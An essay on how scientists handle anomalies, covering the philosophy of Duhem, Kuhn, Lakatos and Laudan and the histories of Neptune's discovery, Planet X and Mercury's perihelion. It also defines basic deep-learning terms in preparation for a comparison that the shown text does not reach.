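# Anomalies resolved within existing theory and anomalies that needed a new one, from planetary orbits to deep learning

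## What an anomaly is, and the ways to remove one

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with a prediction drawn from an accepted theory and its auxiliary assumptions. An auxiliary assumption is a claim that scientists need in order to draw the prediction but that is not part of the theory's basic laws, such as a claim about how many planets the solar system has. Scientists can remove some anomalies by correcting an auxiliary assumption and keeping the theory, but others go away only when scientists replace the theory with one that has different basic laws.

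The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked on anomalies of both kinds. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted, so he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune near that place. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier used much the same reasoning to propose a planet called Vulcan, but no one found it. Einstein's general relativity, a different theory of gravity, later explained Mercury's motion (Lahav and Massimi, 2014, *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*). The question of which kind an anomaly is has since come up in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current AI systems, where very large models do several things that older theory gave little reason to expect.

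### Why a failed prediction does not identify the error

Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not, on their own, imply anything about where a planet will be tonight. An astronomer has to add the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies involved, some account of how light travels through the atmosphere to the telescope, and the assumption that no other body is close enough to matter. Write L for the laws, A₁ to Aₙ for these auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The reasoning then runs:

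1. If L and A₁ and A₂ and … Aₙ are all true, then O.
2. O does not happen.
3. So at least one of L, A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone cannot show whether the law is false, one of the assumptions used with it is false, or there are several errors at once. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who made the point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who later gave it a broader form. Duhem thought that scientists rely on "good sense" to decide where the error is. Lahav and Massimi, writing about present-day cosmology, ask whether anyone has yet improved much on that answer.

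### Four repairs

An anomaly may mean that the measurement is wrong, the calculation is wrong, the prediction left out some object or effect, or the law itself is false.

Measurements depend on theories of their own, and a theorist can challenge those. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gives an example in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). In September 1694 Newton was working on his theory of the Moon, and some data from John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, contradicted it. Newton visited Flamsteed, told him to reinterpret the data and explained how. By October Flamsteed had conceded a correction of about 20 arcseconds (1/180 of a degree). Newton, who by his own account made no observations, also taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light.

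A measurement can also be accurate and still mislead. William Prout proposed in 1815 that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole number of hydrogen weights. Chemists accurately measured chlorine's atomic weight as 35.5, which did not fit. But they wrongly assumed that a gas was a single pure element if no chemical procedure could separate it further. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in mass, and 35.5 is their average weight. The chemist Frederick Soddy later compared the work of measuring atomic weights to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. The explanation took nearly a century to find, and the decisive step came from physicists in Ernest Rutherford's school who were working on a different problem.

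The second repair corrects the mathematics used to get predictions from the laws, and leaves the laws and the data unchanged. Alexis Clairaut did this in 1750 for the slow turning of the Moon's orbit. The third repair adds something the prediction had ignored. Neptune is the famous case, but physicists did the same with beta decay, a form of radioactivity that in the early 1930s seemed to violate the conservation of angular momentum. Niels Bohr and G. P. Thomson were willing to consider that conservation laws might fail. Wolfgang Pauli instead kept the law by proposing an undetected particle, the neutrino. Physicists relied on the neutrino for over twenty years, mainly because it saved a law they trusted, before reactor experiments by Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and their colleagues provided experimental evidence for it in 1956.

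Any of these three repairs resolves the anomaly within the existing theory, because the basic laws stay the same. The fourth replaces those laws and so brings in a new framework. Some cases are hard to classify. Pauli's particle kept the conservation laws intact, but Enrico Fermi's 1934 account of beta decay, which included the particle, described a new kind of interaction between particles. Whether beta decay belongs to the third kind or the fourth depends on which theory one thinks the anomaly challenged. Anyone who sorts anomalies this way therefore has to name the theory first, which is easy for Newtonian astronomy but can be hard elsewhere.

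### Why most anomalies cause no alarm

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, gave a fuller account than Duhem of how scientists choose among these repairs in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his view, most research is puzzle-solving. A field shares a paradigm, by which he means the theory, methods and model solutions that guide its ordinary work, and its members spend their careers extending the paradigm's scope and precision. They assume the paradigm is sound when they work on a puzzle, so if someone fails to solve it, colleagues blame the solver rather than the theory, and Kuhn cites the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools.

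In Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, an anomaly is a violation of the expectations that a paradigm induces. A finding can be an anomaly even if no theorem or law rules it out. In 1895, Wilhelm Roentgen noticed that a screen some distance from his shielded cathode-ray tube was glowing. X-rays did not contradict accepted theories, and physicists already recognized visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation and could have added one more form. The news still shocked them, and Lord Kelvin at first took it for a hoax. Kuhn explains the shock by expectations built into laboratory equipment and the way people used it. If Roentgen's tube gave off rays, so did similar tubes all over Europe, and other experimenters had been failing to control for them.

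There are always some discrepancies between a theory and the world. Kuhn observes in the chapter *The Response to Crisis* that scientists usually resolve even the stubborn ones eventually through ordinary work. A scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would rarely finish anything important. Newtonian predictions for the Moon, the speed of sound and Mercury were wrong for a long time, but few Newtonians seriously questioned the theory as a result.

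Kuhn doubts that there is a general answer to what makes an anomaly urgent, but he describes circumstances that tend to combine. The anomaly may call into question an explicit and fundamental claim of the paradigm, as the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether did for believers in Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. It may block an application that people need, such as the design of calendars in Copernicus's time. Progress in ordinary research can also make an old anomaly more serious. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, cared far more about the weights of substances before and after burning once they had learned to handle gases. An anomaly can become more urgent simply by lasting a long time. When enough of these circumstances accumulate, the field enters a crisis. Its leading researchers turn to the problem, and each proposes a somewhat different modification of the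 theory, until practitioners no longer quite agree on what the paradigm is.

A crisis can end in three ways. Ordinary research may solve the problem after all, the field may leave it to a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate paradigm may appear and a fight over it begin. Kuhn claims that scientists never drop a theory merely because it disagrees with observation. They drop it for another theory, in a single decision that compares both theories with nature and with each other. He means this partly as a historical generalization and partly as something close to a definition, since he adds that people who reject a paradigm without replacing it have stopped doing science. The second reading weakens the claim as a finding, because historical cases can neither support nor refute a claim that is true by definition.

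Kuhn's notion of crisis also does not separate the anomalies that need new laws from those that do not. A crisis can end with the old theory intact, and general relativity explained Mercury's orbit after a crisis in physics to which, by Kuhn's own account, the anomaly in that orbit had not contributed. Kuhn denies that there is a sharp line to find in advance. In his view, competent physicists can disagree about whether the same discrepancy is a routine problem or a refutation. Einstein, for example, saw evidence against Newton's and Maxwell's theories in problems that Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald had treated as puzzles within those theories.

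### Which repairs count as progress

Lakatos wanted a standard for judging repairs that did not depend on the mood of a profession, and he set it out in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He begins with a story to show how serious the problem is. A physicist working before Einstein uses Newton's laws and the accepted starting conditions to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet, but the planet departs from that path.

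The physicist keeps Newton's theory and proposes that a second, unknown planet is disturbing the first. He calculates its mass and orbit, but it is too small for any existing telescope to detect, so an astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger one, which takes three years. The new telescope shows no planet. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, calculates the cloud's location, and asks for money to send up a satellite. When the satellite detects no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field in that region disturbed its instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. He may then think of another hypothesis, or the episode may be forgotten in old journals. No one announces at any stage that Newton's theory has failed, although finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been celebrated as a victory for it.

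Lakatos concludes from the story that a theory like Newton's forbids a particular event only if nothing else is influencing the outcome. The observation therefore contradicts the theory together with the claim that no other relevant cause is at work anywhere in the universe. Nobody can establish that claim by observation, so a physicist who wants to keep the theory can always reject the claim instead. This is the Duhem–Quine point again, applied to this one auxiliary assumption.

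If any theory can be kept despite any result, we should ask what must be given up to keep it. Lakatos therefore judges research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a set of central claims, which he calls its hard core. For Newtonians, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and they decide as a matter of method not to blame these laws when a prediction fails. Instead, they adjust or replace auxiliary assumptions, which Lakatos calls the protective belt.

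Lakatos judges repairs by looking at a series of theories, each of which modifies the one before to deal with an anomaly while keeping its successes. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that would have been surprising or even impossible on earlier knowledge. It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. Lakatos calls a series progressive when it is both, and degenerating otherwise. A repair that only accounts for the known failure predicts nothing new. Neptune is the model of a good repair, because the assumption that saved the theory, an unseen planet, also let astronomers work out where to look for it.

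Lakatos uses the same idea to define falsification, and he too requires a better theory before an old one counts as falsified. On his definition, a theory T is falsified only when a rival T′ explains everything that T got right, predicts novel facts beyond those of T, and has had some of these extra predictions confirmed.

He asks that each change predict something new, but the predictions need to come true only now and then. That leaves much room for stubbornness, as his use of his own story shows. Later in the essay he describes the planet episode as consistently progressive and says that every prediction in it is verified in the end. But in the story he told, the telescope and both satellites find nothing. By his own definitions, that sequence is progressive in theory but not in observation, which makes it degenerating. The mismatch may be a slip, but it shows how much the verdict depends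 on when one judges. If a third satellite found the field, the cloud and the planet might still be there, and the same series of moves would count as a success.

### Kuhn, Lakatos and the trouble with hindsight

Kuhn and Lakatos both think that scientists rightly keep theories in the face of contrary evidence, and both treat the arrival of a successor as the decisive event. Kuhn even said that Lakatos had restated his view in other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) disagrees, with good reason. Kuhn explains the end of a paradigm through the judgment of a community that has lost confidence in it. Lakatos thought that this turned a scientific revolution into something like a religious conversion. He wanted a test that could show a community was wrong, based on whether the changes to a theory predicted anything new and whether those predictions came true.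 Kuhn also describes long periods under one dominant paradigm, with alternatives multiplying in a crisis, whereas Lakatos thought that rival programmes were normal and that nobody should wait for a crisis before developing one.

A test of that kind gives its result late. Lakatos himself says that crucial counterevidence can be told apart from the many ordinary anomalies only in the light of the theory that later explains it. A programme that looks degenerate can also recover. The chemist Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that Prout's hypothesis had no foundation, and half a century later Rutherford's school revived it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement and active help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in tested intelligence by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn documented large gains in scores over one or two generations, which heredity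 could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, turned this weakness into a dilemma. If scientists and funding bodies abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes give up one that was about to recover. If they may ignore the criterion, it is hard to see what it is for, or how it differs from a rule that anything goes. Lakatos replied that his criterion is for appraising research, not for giving advice, and that people may go on working in a degenerating programme as long as they admit openly how badly it is doing. This fairly describes honest conduct, but he thereby concedes that the criterion gives no guidance on what to do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to the dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend, and treats the problem as still open.

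The word "novel" also caused difficulty. Astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for decades before general relativity, so under the original definition Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining it, though most physicists thought it deserved a great deal. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact can also count as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not designed to explain it. Lakatos accepted the change. It looks like an improvement, but it makes the verdict depend on what a theory's inventors were trying to do. That is harder to establish than when a fact was discovered, particularly in a field where people already know the puzzling result when they build their theories.

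Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, held in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that an unsolved problem raises serious doubt about a theory only once another theory has solved it. Until then, nobody can be sure whether the trouble lies in the theory, in the data, or in a fact that does not need explaining. It may also be unclear which field should explain it. In the nineteenth century, biologists, chemists and physicists all tried to account for Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Caamaño-Alegre, in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*, argues that Laudan goes too far. She sides with Alan Musgrave, who pointed out that Mercury's orbit was a genuine problem for Newton's theory well before anyone had a better one. She seems right, and Kuhn's account also requires this, since in it scientists first become aware of an anomaly and then search for a replacement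 theory because of it. Laudan's claim is more defensible as one about degree, because an old discrepancy is far harder to set aside once a rival theory has explained it.

Laudan also drew attention to anomalies that don't contradict a theory, which he called non-refuting anomalies. Newton's mechanics allows planets to circle the Sun in any direction and at any tilt. It did not explain why they all go round the same way and in nearly the same plane, while the older astronomy of Descartes had an explanation. To keep the category from including every unexplained fact, Caamaño-Alegre adds the condition that the phenomenon should closely resemble the things the theory already explains, or have a close causal connection with them. The planets' orbits easily meet this condition, since Newtonian mechanics is about how bodies move under forces. The condition matters for any young science whose theories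 explain little, because critics of such theories more often object that they leave something unexplained than that they are wrong.

### Terms from machine learning

The puzzles of deep learning require a few terms. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers, which turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, mainly the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units; large networks have billions. Engineers train a network on examples with known answers, and the loss measures how far its outputs are from those answers. They usually reduce the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all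 the parameters, L(θ) is the loss and η is the step size. Training error is the network's rate of mistakes on the examples it trained on, and test error is its rate on examples held back from training. A network generalizes when its test error is low, and it overfits when its training error is low but its test error is high. Weight decay, a common precaution against overfitting, also shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. The step then replaces θ with (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ), where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage, and a connection keeps a large weight only if that weight reduces the loss enough.

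## The orbit of Uranus and the discovery of Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then searched old star catalogues and found that several observers, beginning with Flamsteed, had recorded the planet between 1690 and 1771 and taken it for a star. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, so by 1821 astronomers had followed it for less than half an orbit since its discovery. The older records more than tripled the span of observations.

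### The errors in Bouvard's tables

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables in Paris that predicted the future positions of Uranus. He used Newton's laws and allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, but he could find no orbit that fitted both the observations made before 1781 and those made since. He decided that the older observations were too imprecise to trust and used only the later ones.

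The tables became inaccurate within a few years. By late 1846, according to the Cambridge mathematician John Couch Adams in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune*, they were off by more than 120 arcseconds, and the error was still growing rapidly. That is about a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon, too small for the naked eye to notice but far larger than the errors of a good observatory. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, gives a lower figure of 50 to 100 arcseconds for the unexplained deviations at the time. The figures probably differ because Adams was comparing the planet with Bouvard's tables, which had faults of their own. The discrepancy also varied in a puzzling way. It grew until about 1800, levelled off, shrank during the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830, and was larger than ever by the 1840s.

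Few people expected a quick answer. In 1834 George Airy, who became Astronomer Royal the next year, doubted that anyone could locate an unseen planet from its effect on Uranus. He was sure that no one could do so until observers had followed Uranus through several revolutions, which would have taken centuries. In 1837 he wrote that the errors in longitude were increasing "with fearful rapidity". These letters appear in DIO's *Selected Excerpts of Correspondence, Concerning the Discovery of Neptune*.

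### The explanations open to astronomers

Bouvard's explanation, that the old observers had measured badly, became less convincing once his tables also failed to match new observations. Adams pointed out that the old positions, apart from Flamsteed's first, were consistent with one another.

The calculation might also be at fault. Astronomers calculated perturbations, the slight changes planets cause in one another's orbits, as long sums of terms, and someone could have left a term out or got one wrong. Airy leaned towards this explanation in 1837. In March 1842 the French astronomer Charles Delaunay announced that he had found missing terms for Uranus, and Le Verrier replied two weeks later that one of them did not exist. Le Verrier explained that the dispute mattered because missing terms might have accounted for the tables' errors, while false ones would have confused the theory for years.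 Delaunay conceded in April that the existing tables already included his terms implicitly.

Another proposal was that a comet had struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single impact could not explain why the orbit kept changing. Some astronomers suggested that a thin medium was slowing Uranus down, and others that it had a massive moon. Krajnović reports that neither idea fitted more than a century of observations. The remaining explanations were an unseen planet or a fault in the law of gravity.

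Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, the leading German astronomer of his generation, calculated the effects of a change to Newton's law of gravity. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (Krajnović, 2021) describes an unpublished manuscript of 1823 in which he suggested that one body might attract two others with different strengths even at the same distance. Saturn could then act on Uranus as though it had one mass and on the Sun as though it had another. Two of his students prepared the observations and worked out the deviations, and Bessel obtained a mass for Saturn of 1/2482.2 of the Sun's from its action on the Sun and 1/2427.7 from its action on Uranus. The difference is only about 2 percent, but the value for Uranus conflicted with the mass needed to explain Saturn's effect on Jupiter. Bessel gave up the idea in October of that year. He also ran pendulum experiments with gold, lead, marble, water and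 other materials to test whether gravity affected them differently, and eventually became convinced that Newton's law was right and that an outer planet was disturbing Uranus.

It is harder to say who believed that the law of gravitation changed with distance. Adams writes only that "some" had supposed it. Airy is reputed to have come close to doubting the law, though in his letter of 1837 he blamed the perturbations instead.

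Adams and Le Verrier both refused to consider a new law of gravity until everything else had failed, and for much the same reason. Le Verrier wrote that people had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, and closer study had always proved them wrong. Adams expected this discrepancy, like earlier ones, to end up confirming the law. They were treating Newton's laws as what Lakatos called a hard core, which was sensible given past experience. But past successes could not guarantee the next one, and Le Verrier later met the exception in Mercury. Adams also complained that the rival hypotheses about Uranus were impossible to test by exact calculation. Bessel had in fact tested one change to the law this way and rejected it based on the results, but he had never published the work.

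### Working backwards from Uranus

In the summer of 1845 François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory, urged Le Verrier to take up the problem. Le Verrier presented his first memoir to the French Academy of Sciences on 10 November, but it did not propose a new planet. Laskar (2017) explains in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* that he first wanted to recalculate from scratch how Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus. Le Verrier seems to have done all the work himself, and about 1,300 manuscript pages of his calculations survive.

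Le Verrier's second memoir, of 1 June 1846, compared the improved theory with observation. He reprocessed the old observations and added 262 modern ones. Correcting the mathematics removed a noticeable part of the error in the tables for 1845, so Airy's suspicion had been partly right, but the remaining error was still much larger than the errors of observation. Le Verrier then rejected the other explanations one by one and concluded that a planet well beyond Uranus was acting on it continuously and slowly.

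Finding it meant reversing the usual calculation. William Whewell, the Cambridge historian of science, observed that some of the best mathematicians had spent generations on the problem of working out perturbations from known planets. Here they had the perturbations and needed the planet. Today mathematicians call this an inverse problem, in which one infers a cause from its measured effects. In outline, the method ran as follows:

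1. Assume a distance for the unseen planet.
2. Calculate how a planet at that distance would shift Uranus, leaving its mass, direction and other details as unknowns.
3. Compare the resulting path with the observed positions of Uranus.
4. Adjust the unknowns to make the remaining differences as small as possible, then try another distance if the fit is still poor.

The calculation had to start from an assumed distance because a planet's pull depends on its mass M and its distance R roughly as M/R², so a heavy planet far away and a lighter one nearer can have similar effects. Both men took their starting value from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no physical theory behind it. The rule gives planetary distances as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Setting n = 6 gives 19.6 AU, close to Uranus's true distance, and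 astronomers had found the first asteroids near the distance for n = 3. For the next planet, n = 7 gives 38.8 AU, about twice as far out as Uranus.

A further difficulty was that nobody knew how Uranus would move without the unseen planet. Astronomers had fitted an ellipse to its observed path, and that path already included the planet's influence. Krajnović illustrates the point with a formula from a modern analysis by Lai and colleagues, for the difference Δφ between the observed and predicted longitude of Uranus:

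Δφ = −γ sin[2(u − n)t] + β₁(u − n)t + β₂ + β₃ sin(ut) + β₄ cos(ut)

Here u and n are the angular speeds of Uranus and Neptune, and t is the time since 1822, when the two planets were in line on the same side of the Sun. The γ term comes from Neptune's pull, and the β terms come from the error in the ellipse that astronomers assumed for Uranus. Krajnović's fit gives γ as about 550 arcseconds and β₃ as about 505. Uranus orbits the Sun almost twice for each orbit of Neptune, so n is about half of u, and 2(u − n) is close to u. The two large terms therefore have nearly the same period and opposite signs, and in the early nineteenth century they almost cancelled. For 1845 they come to about −547 and +499 arcseconds, and the smaller terms bring the total to about −73.

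Most of Neptune's effect on Uranus looked like a slightly different ellipse for Uranus's orbit. Le Verrier and Adams had to correct that ellipse and find Neptune at the same time, using the small part of the effect that was left. The modern version of the problem has seven unknowns: four for the orbit of Uranus, and Neptune's period, mass and date of alignment.

Adams had planned his attempt in July 1841, while he was a student. His first solution, in 1843, assumed a circular orbit for the new planet, and later ones allowed an eccentric (elongated) one. By his own account, he gave results to James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, in September 1845, and to Airy in October. He did not publish them until after the discovery. Krajnović writes that several historians doubt the date on the surviving note to Airy because it is not in Adams's handwriting.

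Le Verrier's memoir of June 1846 gave the planet a heliocentric longitude of 325° for 1 January 1847, with a possible error of about 10°. Heliocentric longitude is the direction of a body as seen from the Sun, measured in degrees around the plane of the Earth's orbit. Airy saw that Le Verrier's figure nearly matched Adams's, which helped persuade him that someone should search for the planet. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because the two men, though they worked independently, used largely the same observations and assumed the same distance for the planet. An error in the observations or the distance could have misled both.

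As a better test, Airy asked Adams and Le Verrier whether their planet would also account for the tables' errors in the distance of Uranus from the Sun, which Greenwich observations had revealed. He sent the question to Adams in November 1845 and received no reply. Le Verrier answered at once and impressed him.

On 31 August Le Verrier presented a third memoir, which gave a full orbit and a mass for the predicted planet. Including the planet reduced the errors in Uranus's calculated position to a few arcseconds for both old and modern observations. He also predicted that the planet would show a disc about 3.3 arcseconds wide, which would distinguish it from the stars in a good telescope.

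### The searches in Berlin and Cambridge

Johann Gottfried Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier on 23 September 1846. The director, Johann Encke, was celebrating his birthday and let Galle use the telescope that night. A student, Heinrich Louis d'Arrest, joined him. They first looked for a disc but found none. D'Arrest suggested checking the sky against the Berlin Academy's new star charts, and in Encke's office they found the sheet for that region, *Hora XXI*, drawn by Carl Bremiker. Galle called out the positions of stars while d'Arrest compared them with the chart. Soon after midnight they reached a star of the eighth magnitude, too faint for the naked eye but easy to see in a telescope, that was not on the chart, and by the following night it had moved.

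Le Verrier put the error in his prediction at 52 arcminutes, and Krajnović's figures for the night of the discovery give 59. Neptune was less than one degree from its predicted position by either figure.

Challis had been searching from Cambridge since 29 July. Airy had proposed a zone 30° long and 10° wide, centred on longitude 325°, and estimated that three passes over it would take 300 hours of clear sky. Challis was to list every star in the zone more than once and look for one that had moved. He later admitted in *Account of Observations at the Cambridge Observatory* that he had recorded the planet on 4 and 12 August without knowing it. He had begun to compare the 12 August list with one from 30 July, mainly to check that his method worked, but stopped after star 39. The planet was star 49, and it was missing from the 30 July list because it had moved into the zone between the two dates.

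Challis missed the planet for a second time on 29 September. After reading Le Verrier's advice to look for a disc, he picked out one object among some 300 and had his assistant write that it seemed to have one. The object was Neptune, but he could not check it the next night, and on 1 October he learned of Galle's discovery.

Challis said that he had not known that the chart *Hora XXI* existed, and that with it he could have skipped the first sweep of the sky. The chart did speed up the Berlin search, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the two searches, since Challis had enough observations by 12 August to find the planet without any map. Airy had also told him in July where to buy the Berlin maps, and according to Krajnović, Challis already had the neighbouring sheet, *Hora XXII*, which covered Neptune's position in August. His other reasons seem more convincing. He was busy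 with comet calculations, expected a long search and put off comparing his observations until he had more time. He also admitted that he had had too little confidence in the theory.

### Why the direction was right and the orbit wrong

Neptune turned out to follow a very different orbit from either prediction. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory found that French observers had recorded it as a star on 8 and 10 May 1795. With half a century of positions he could calculate a reliable orbit. Krajnović compares the predictions with modern values:

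| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Distance when discovered (AU) | 33 | 32 | about 30 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |

Le Verrier had also stated limits for his planet's average distance from the Sun, from 35.04 to 37.90 AU, and the true value lay well outside them. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, concluded that Neptune was not the planet of the calculations and that Galle's discovery was "a happy accident". He also reasoned that a planet with a period of 217 years would circle the Sun about twice for every five orbits of Uranus, and that a regular ratio like this can build up special effects, which Le Verrier had not considered. Neptune actually completes about one orbit for every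 two of Uranus. In Paris, the physicist Jacques Babinet claimed in August 1848 that nobody any longer identified Neptune with Le Verrier's planet, and he proposed another planet, Hyperion, to account for the difference.

Le Verrier replied that the observations had fixed the planet's direction much better than its distance. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and passed it in 1822. Before then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and held Uranus back. The date of this change shows when the two planets were in line, and so Neptune's direction, almost regardless of its distance. A larger mass could make up for placing Neptune too far away, but no choice of mass could make up for placing it in the wrong direction. Le Verrier admitted that he had placed Neptune a little too far away and made it a little too big, though his estimate of its mass was about twice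 the true value.

That explains the direction in 1822, but Galle was looking in 1846. On a circular orbit with a period of 217 years, the planet would have covered about 40° in those 24 years, whereas Neptune covered about 52°. The eccentricity of Le Verrier's fitted orbit made up most of the difference, because it brought the planet closest to the Sun, where a planet moves fastest, during those years. In 1946 the French astronomer André Danjon drew the orbits and showed that both predicted paths approach Neptune's true path in the years around the discovery.

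Adams's attempt to improve his solution fits this account. He thought his orbit too eccentric to be likely, and on 2 September 1846 he sent Airy a solution with a slightly smaller distance, which reduced the eccentricity and moved the longitude from about 325° to 323°. He then extrapolated to a still smaller distance and suggested a longitude of 315° 20′. The new distance was closer to the truth, but the direction was now almost 12° off. Adams had partly corrected the error in distance, but he had also removed much of the error in eccentricity that had been compensating for it.

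Peirce was right that neither man had found Neptune's orbit and that Le Verrier was too confident in his limits. But Galle only needed to know where to point a telescope, and the observations of Uranus gave good information about that. The timing was somewhat lucky, since by Le Verrier's reckoning Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only from 1812 to 1842, and he said that asking for its position long afterwards was asking for a miracle. Even so, his orbit gave Neptune's direction to within 7.5° over 80 years, with the largest errors at the two ends, so the match was not just an accident of a single night.

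Neptune could explain the anomaly even if Le Verrier had predicted its orbit poorly. William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton in October 1846, and its motion let astronomers measure the planet's mass directly. Peirce repeated his calculation with that mass and changed his mind about the cause of the disturbance. Neptune, on its actual orbit, accounted for the motion of Uranus, including Flamsteed's observation of 1690, which had given both Le Verrier and Adams their largest errors. Astronomers did not need to change Newton's laws or add the hypothetical planet Hyperion.

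### How long the explanation took

The time it took to explain the anomaly depends on the starting date. Bouvard knew when he published his tables in 1821 that he could not fit the old and new positions of Uranus together, and Galle saw Neptune in 1846, about 25 years later. The delay was about ten and a half months from Le Verrier's first memoir on Uranus (10 November 1845), 114 days from his first predicted position for Neptune (1 June 1846), and just over three weeks from his full orbit for it (31 August 1846).

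For most of the 25 years, astronomers had no prediction to test. They collected observations, blamed errors in old ones, checked perturbations and, in Bessel's case, tried a different law of gravity. The months in which they are said to have solved the problem of Uranus therefore cover only the test of a prediction. Airy's pessimism in 1834 was reasonable, and in 1840 someone could have fairly argued that the law of gravity was wrong because the anomaly had gone unexplained for so long.

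### Planet X

With Neptune included, small differences of a few arcseconds remained between the calculated and observed positions of Uranus. The American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed them to another planet, which he called Planet X. He used the same kind of inverse calculation as Le Verrier, and in 1915 he published predicted positions for a planet of about seven times the Earth's mass. He died the next year without finding it.

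In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, working at Lowell's observatory, discovered Pluto about six degrees from one of the predicted positions. At first this seemed to repeat the success of Neptune's discovery, but Pluto was too faint to be as large as Lowell had predicted. After astronomers discovered its moon Charon in 1978, they could calculate that Pluto has only about a five-hundredth of the Earth's mass, too little to have measurably disturbed Uranus. Pluto's closeness to the predicted position was the kind of coincidence that Peirce had wrongly suspected in Neptune's case.

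Some astronomers kept looking for a larger Planet X until Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989. The spacecraft's path gave a more accurate mass for Neptune, about half a percent lower than the value in use. In 1993 Myles Standish of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory recalculated the orbit of Uranus with the new mass, and the unexplained differences disappeared. Lowell had proposed Planet X to explain errors that came largely from the wrong mass for Neptune.

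## Mercury's orbit, from Vulcan to general relativity

Le Verrier began studying Mercury before he turned to Uranus. Arago suggested the subject to him in 1840, and *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* dates his provisional theory of the planet to 1843. The theory did not match observations well enough, and he returned to Mercury after the discovery of Neptune. In September 1859 he published his result in a letter to the astronomer Hervé Faye. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was moving forward about 38 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. At that rate, the excess would take more than three million years to add up to one full turn.

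### A small remainder after a large subtraction

If the Sun's inverse-square pull were the only force on a planet, the planet would follow the same ellipse forever. Other planets disturb Mercury, and one lasting effect is that its ellipse slowly turns in its own plane. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, estimate this effect by spreading each outer planet's mass around its orbit to form a ring. Such a ring pulls Mercury slightly away from the Sun, and pulls harder when Mercury is farther out. As a first approximation, the perihelion then moves forward in each orbit by

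Δφ = (3π/2)(M/M☉)(p/R)³ radians

where M is the planet's mass, M☉ the Sun's mass and R the radius of the ring. The length p is a(1 − e²), where a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e is the eccentricity of its orbit, and it comes to 55.46 million kilometres. For Venus the formula gives about 120 arcseconds per century, and a correction for Venus's closeness adds another 49. Detailed calculations give 278, so the ring model is only good for the rough size of the effect.

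Berche and Medina also reproduce the full accounting by the American astronomer Gerald Clemence, who published it in 1947:

| Source of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| Saturn | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.5 |
| Uranus and Neptune | 0.2 |
| All planets | 531.5 |
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
| Total observed from the Earth | 5,599.7 |
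| Unexplained remainder | 42.6 |

The largest entry comes from the Earth's axis, which slowly changes direction and shifts the reference point from which astronomers measure longitude. Without that shift, Mercury's perihelion advances by about 574 arcseconds per century. The other planets contribute more than twelve times as much of this advance as the unexplained remainder, so an 8 percent error in their contribution would have been enough to hide the anomaly or double it.

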